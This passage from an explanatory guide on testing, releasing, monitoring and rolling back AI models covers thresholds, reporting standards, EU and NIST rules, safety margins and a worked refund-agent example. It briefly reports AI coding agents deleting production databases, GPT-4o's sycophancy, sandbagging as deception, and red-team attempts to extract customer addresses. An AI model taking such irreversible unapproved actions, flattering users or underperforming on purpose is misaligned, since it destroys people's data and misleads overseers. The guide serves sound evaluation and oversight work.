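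Early reports said PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, but Railway recovered the data within days. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss". Such monitors are a good source of ideas for tests, but they don't reliably show how much damage an incident did or how common similar incidents are.

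These measures are still necessary with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database after mistaking a live environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a new fault can affect. A developer might start with staff, who use the exact version the public will get, then add volunteers, and then give the update to a random 1% of users. If the other users keep the old version, the developer can compare the two groups over the same days, so a holiday or news event won't distort the result.

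The size of the first group of users to receive a release determines which failures it can reveal. Even on a service with ten million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 1% of users on the first day.

The first group must also include every type of server and every way of using the product. Some faults take time to appear, so each stage needs a minimum length, or soak period. Anthropic now plans soak periods and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude Code less capable.

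A staged release is useful only if the developer measures the right things. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a small first stage, but it measured approval and usage, so it could not show much about sycophancy.

### Comparing live rates with forecasts

A developer that has forecast how often a model will misbehave needs to decide, before release, how far the rate in actual use must differ from the forecast to trigger an investigation.

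Suppose the forecast for one behaviour is 20 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the developer labels a random sample of 50,000 conversations a day. It expects 10 cases, but chance alone will produce 16 or more on about 5% of days. If the developer sets the alarm threshold at 16 cases and tracks 20 behaviours with similar thresholds, it will get about one false alarm a day, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Raising the threshold to 22 cases would reduce this to about one false alarm every ten weeks.

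The higher threshold could miss a smaller increase on any one day, so the developer should also check weekly totals. It should compare live rates with the previous model's as well, because a forecast can be wrong by a large factor. The developer should investigate every instance of the worst failures, such as a deleted customer database, without applying a statistical threshold.

### Checking conversations while protecting privacy

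Developers need to sample real conversations to find problems that nobody has reported, but people often tell chatbots private things. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback. It says that these restrictions protected privacy in 2025 but also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to find the faults.

A reasonable compromise is to let software do most of the checking. It can detect some signs of trouble, such as failed tool calls, repeated requests or unexpected characters, without anyone reading the content. For other problems, software can remove names and other identifying details from a random sample of conversations before a language model labels them, and staff see only the totals. If a total looks suspicious, a few authorised people can read a small number of conversations from users who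 have agreed, with a record of who read what.

Such a sample is not fully representative, because users who refuse may have different conversations from those who agree. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, since a detailed story can identify its author. Developers should therefore delete the samples when they no longer need them.

Conversations that users report are a useful addition to the random sample but can't replace it, because people report what annoys them and few would report an answer that flatters them.

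### Reports from users and outside researchers

User reports eventually led Anthropic to the causes of both declines, but at first it could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. In 2025 it also lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it did not immediately suspect that day's server change.

A user's report of a failure is much more useful if the product automatically adds the time, the software version and the type of server. The developer can then check whether complaints rose after a particular change or came mostly from one group of servers. With the user's permission, the report should also include the conversation, so that engineers can try to reproduce the fault.

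*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind reporting in software security. It proposes a standard report form and agreed rules for outside researchers, which would make flaws easier to report, reproduce and rank by urgency. Companies would also invite reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because methods for getting around one company's safeguards often work on another's models.

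This is a proposal by experts and does not test whether such a system works. The cases above support parts of it. A programme that accepted only security flaws would have excluded flattery and forgetfulness. The PocketOS deletion involved several companies, each of which could fix only part of the problem.

An open programme may attract many poor reports, but a standard form makes these quicker to reject. Published flaws may also help attackers, so researchers can give companies time to fix a flaw before publishing it, as is common in software security. A fixed delay is harder to justify when the flaw is already harming users who don't know about it.

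### When to roll back

Developers should decide before release what would make them return to the previous version, because afterwards they will have reasons to explain away a bad result. The criteria might include any irreversible action that the user did not approve, or a serious type of misbehaviour that exceeds its threshold in two successive samples. Someone must have the authority to act on these criteria at any hour.

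The previous version also has to be ready to run. After two days of monitoring GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

A developer can roll back an update without knowing the cause of a problem. In September 2025, Anthropic reversed a change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the suspected fault on that model. An unnecessary rollback makes a system somewhat slower or less convenient, but this is usually less harmful than further weeks of bad answers. The decision is harder if the update also fixed a dangerous fault, because a rollback would bring that fault back.

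Restoring the old model does not undo actions the new one took as an agent. The systems that agents use should therefore delay deletions and payments where possible and keep backups that agents cannot reach.

### Retesting after each change

Changes to the model, system prompt, tools or servers can make earlier test results out of date. The developer should keep a dated list of these changes and rerun a fixed set of tests after each one, through the same product that customers use.

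Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. Six changes have 64 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. It is more practical to test the combination that will go to users and, if it does worse than the old version, test it again with each change removed in turn. That takes seven tests, although it may not identify the cause if two changes each do the same damage.

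Detecting small declines requires large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,900 independent attempts on each version. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce this number. A quick check on 100 tasks will catch a badly broken update but will usually miss a decline as small as the one in Claude Code.

Companies that build on someone else's model also may not know when it changes. So the shop in the earlier examples could run its 200 refund questions every week, and whenever it changes its own prompt or refund system. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which protects against changes from new training but not against faults in the servers. In August 2025, a customer who had never switched from Sonnet 4 could still have received worse answers because of such faults.

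## Reporting the results and deciding on release

The person who decides on a release often did not run the tests. To judge a score, that person needs to know how the testers got it, because a different scaffold, token budget or rule about cheating could have changed the conclusion.

### What a report must contain

AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments tells researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also report the changes that did not raise the score. This helps readers because researchers could report a best score of 40% after an afternoon's work or after fifty failed attempts to improve on it, and only the second is good support for claiming that 40% is the system's ceiling.

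A reader needs at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of the test, company that served it, reasoning setting, safeguards on or off |
| Prompts and scaffold | Full text of the prompts, version of the scaffold's code |
| Tools and computing resources | Every tool, internet access, memory limits |
| Token budget | Limit per attempt, share of runs that reached it, and a capability curve if there is one |
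| Runs | Number of tasks, runs per task, and any runs left out |
| Spread | Margin of error, results for each wording, and pass^k for claims about dependability |
| Scoring | Scoring method, how often it agreed with people, treatment of cheating |
| Elicitation | Everything the testers tried, on which tasks, and why they stopped |
| Known failures | Typical and worst failures, with transcripts |
| Claim | Ceiling, floor or rate, and the users and conditions it covers |

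Testers have good reasons to keep some of this private. Published questions can end up in training data, and a working method for getting around safeguards would help attackers. They can give such details to a regulator or an outside reviewer instead, and state publicly what they withheld.

### Old models and claims about "AI"

Academic papers often leave out these basic facts. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a research database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that evaluated language models. To compare the models, they used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150.

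In the 12,668 papers that could be analysed this way, the median gap between the tested model and the best public model of the time was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave test dates, and the researchers had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates may tend to use newer models.

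The findings about reporting do not depend on those dates. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Someone who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the study used a small, old model without reasoning or web search.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions a better model would overturn. Testing an old model is reasonable if a hospital still uses it, as long as the conclusion is about that model. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, and want journals to enforce it and funders to require it.

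### Testing with and without safeguards

A low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model lacks the ability or that its safeguards stopped it from helping. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should therefore test models both with and without safeguards, and report both results. The researchers, from FAR.AI, illustrated this with four models that are now long out of date:

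| Model | Correct answers on hazardous chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 looks about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro if we compare only their compliance. But o1 had much more chemistry knowledge, so it would be more dangerous if someone stole its weights or found a way around its safeguards. GPT-4o looks the same as o1 on knowledge, but it complied with half of the dangerous requests, which a test of knowledge alone would not show.

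The example shows why both tests are useful, but it is not a proper risk assessment. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. A model's ability to answer such questions is also weak evidence that it could help someone make a weapon.

### What current rules ask for

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains detailed requirements on elicitation. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

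Appendix 3.2 of the Code commits signatories to using state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Its examples include fine-tuning, improving prompts, and changing the amount of computation, the scaffold and the tools. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model as it is expected to be used, for example with the same tools.

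Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the developer must explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The developer must also justify the decision to release the model and state what would invalidate that justification.

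The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples have a 59% chance of missing a fault that affects 10% of runs, compared with 4% for 30 samples.

The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

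The Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

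The rules still leave many choices to the developer. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make biological tests hard to compare between companies. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers do not have to disclose certain choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. This weakens ceiling claims, because a developer could stop improving its prompts while the score is still comfortably low, describe its method truthfully and leave readers with the wrong impression. It could avoid this by committing in advance to a stopping rule, such as continuing until five new techniques in a row have failed to raise the score.

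Guidance in the United States is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University researchers responded with their findings on agent reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In a separate publication, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method that often measures the uncertainty of scores more precisely.

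*Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, whose ten members include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States, wrote it for outside evaluators. The network advises them to score every model in the same way but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, state whether safeguards were on, and keep full logs, including those of any language model used as a judge.

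The network also recommends dividing a test into separate parts. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, adjust prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. This makes the final score less precise, since a test with 200 tasks would leave only 40 to 60 for it. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in each part usually matters more.

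The document does not cover tests of agents, trials with people or the interpretation of results. A developer could follow all of its advice and still not know whether a score is low enough for release.

### How wide a safety margin to keep

The Code requires developers to use a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail, but the Code does not specify how wide it should be.

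One simple rule is to treat a model as below the danger threshold only if

*S* + 1.64 × *SE* + *G* < *T*,

where *S* is the score without safeguards, *SE* is its standard error, *G* is the largest plausible gain from later elicitation, and *T* is the threshold.

A larger test can justify a narrower margin between a model's score and the threshold. Suppose experts set the threshold at 60%, and a model scores 38% on 200 tasks, with a standard error of 3.4 points. Suppose also that better elicitation has raised the scores of similar models by up to 14 points after release. Adding those 14 points and 1.645 standard errors (for a one-sided 95% confidence bound) to the score gives 57.6%, just below the threshold. With the same score on only 50 tasks, the standard error would be 6.9 points and the total would be 63.3%, above the threshold.

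The developer can estimate *G* by retesting its older models with the best current methods. This is only a rough guide, because newer models may gain more from a large token budget. A margin in percentage points also doesn't suit time horizons, which grow by multiplication. For example, AISI's estimated cyber horizon grew about sevenfold with a larger token budget, so a tester with the smaller budget would have needed a sevenfold margin just to cover that change. Running the larger test is usually better than guessing the margin.

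New versions need a margin too if the developer runs its full tests only occasionally. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they more than triple in six months.

Wide margins are most justified when a mistake could cause enormous harm and the developer can't reverse the release. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, and people can spend years improving the model's prompts, tools and training. The testers had only a few weeks and could not try techniques invented later.

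The objection is that wide margins stop useful releases. If *G* were 25 points instead of 14 in the example, any model scoring above about 30% would fail, although many such models might never become dangerous. The knowledge that helps a model on a biological weapons test also helps researchers develop vaccines, so a very wide margin could rule out the most useful models. A fixed margin also rewards poor testing, because a developer that elicits its model well gets a higher score and may fail where a careless competitor would pass.

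Developers can partly answer this objection by narrowing the margin when they have done more elicitation, provided that outsiders check the work. A model that fails the rule may also still be released, because the Code allows the developer to restrict access or add safeguards and then reassess the risk. This works fairly well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access, but badly when users can download the weights and remove the safeguards. A wide margin is therefore easier to justify for downloadable weights, even though it will block some harmless models.

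### From raw results to a decision

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples wants its customer-service agent to pay refunds itself. It fixes the model version, prompts, tools and token budget, then gets these invented results:

| Test | Raw result |
|---|---|
| Two experienced testers spend ten days trying to get another customer's address, with 400 attempts in each condition | 57 successes without safety instructions, 3 with them |
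| 200 difficult refund cases, five runs each | 940 of 1,000 runs correct; all five runs correct in 164 cases |
| Replay of 20,000 past chats with a simulated refund system | 1,600 payments, of which staff find 24 wrong |

The shop can't claim that the agent is unable to reveal another customer's address, because three attempts succeeded even with the safety instructions. It therefore changes the lookup tool so that the agent receives only the records of the customer who is logged in. The testers make another 400 attempts over ten days, and all of them fail. The shop can now make three claims:

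- Ceiling: with the new lookup tool, two experienced testers found no way to get another customer's address in 400 attempts over ten days.
- Floor: on difficult refund cases like those in the test, the agent was correct in all five runs for 82% of cases (95% interval: 76% to 87%).
- Rate: in chats like those in the replay, about 1.5% of the agent's refund payments would be wrong (95% interval: 1.0% to 2.2%).

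The ceiling claim has no percentage because an attacker looks for the weakest point instead of choosing attempts at random. The change to the tool is better evidence than the 400 failed attempts, since the agent can't reveal records it never receives. The floor claim uses the stricter 82% figure instead of the 94% average. The rate claim covers only payments, so the shop would need a separate estimate of how often the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

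With 50,000 chats a month, the shop should expect about 4,000 payments, of which roughly 60 would be wrong. If the average error is £40, that costs £2,400 a month, and a single large mistake could cost much more. The shop should not let the agent pay refunds of any size without a check.

If a member of staff reviews every payment and catches 90% of the errors, about six wrong payments a month will remain. At one minute each, the checks take about 67 hours a month. But people who see correct payments 98.5% of the time may start approving them without reading. The shop can measure this by adding some payments that it knows to be wrong. If staff catch only half of those, about 30 real errors a month will get through.

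The shop therefore releases the agent but requires staff to approve every payment. If the live error rate matches the forecast after two months, the shop will let the agent pay refunds of up to £25 without approval, with a daily limit on the total. Staff will also check a sample of refused refunds, because wrongly refused refunds don't appear in the list of payments. The shop will reconsider the decision if more than 2.2% of a month's payments are wrong, or if the model, the prompt or a tool changes.
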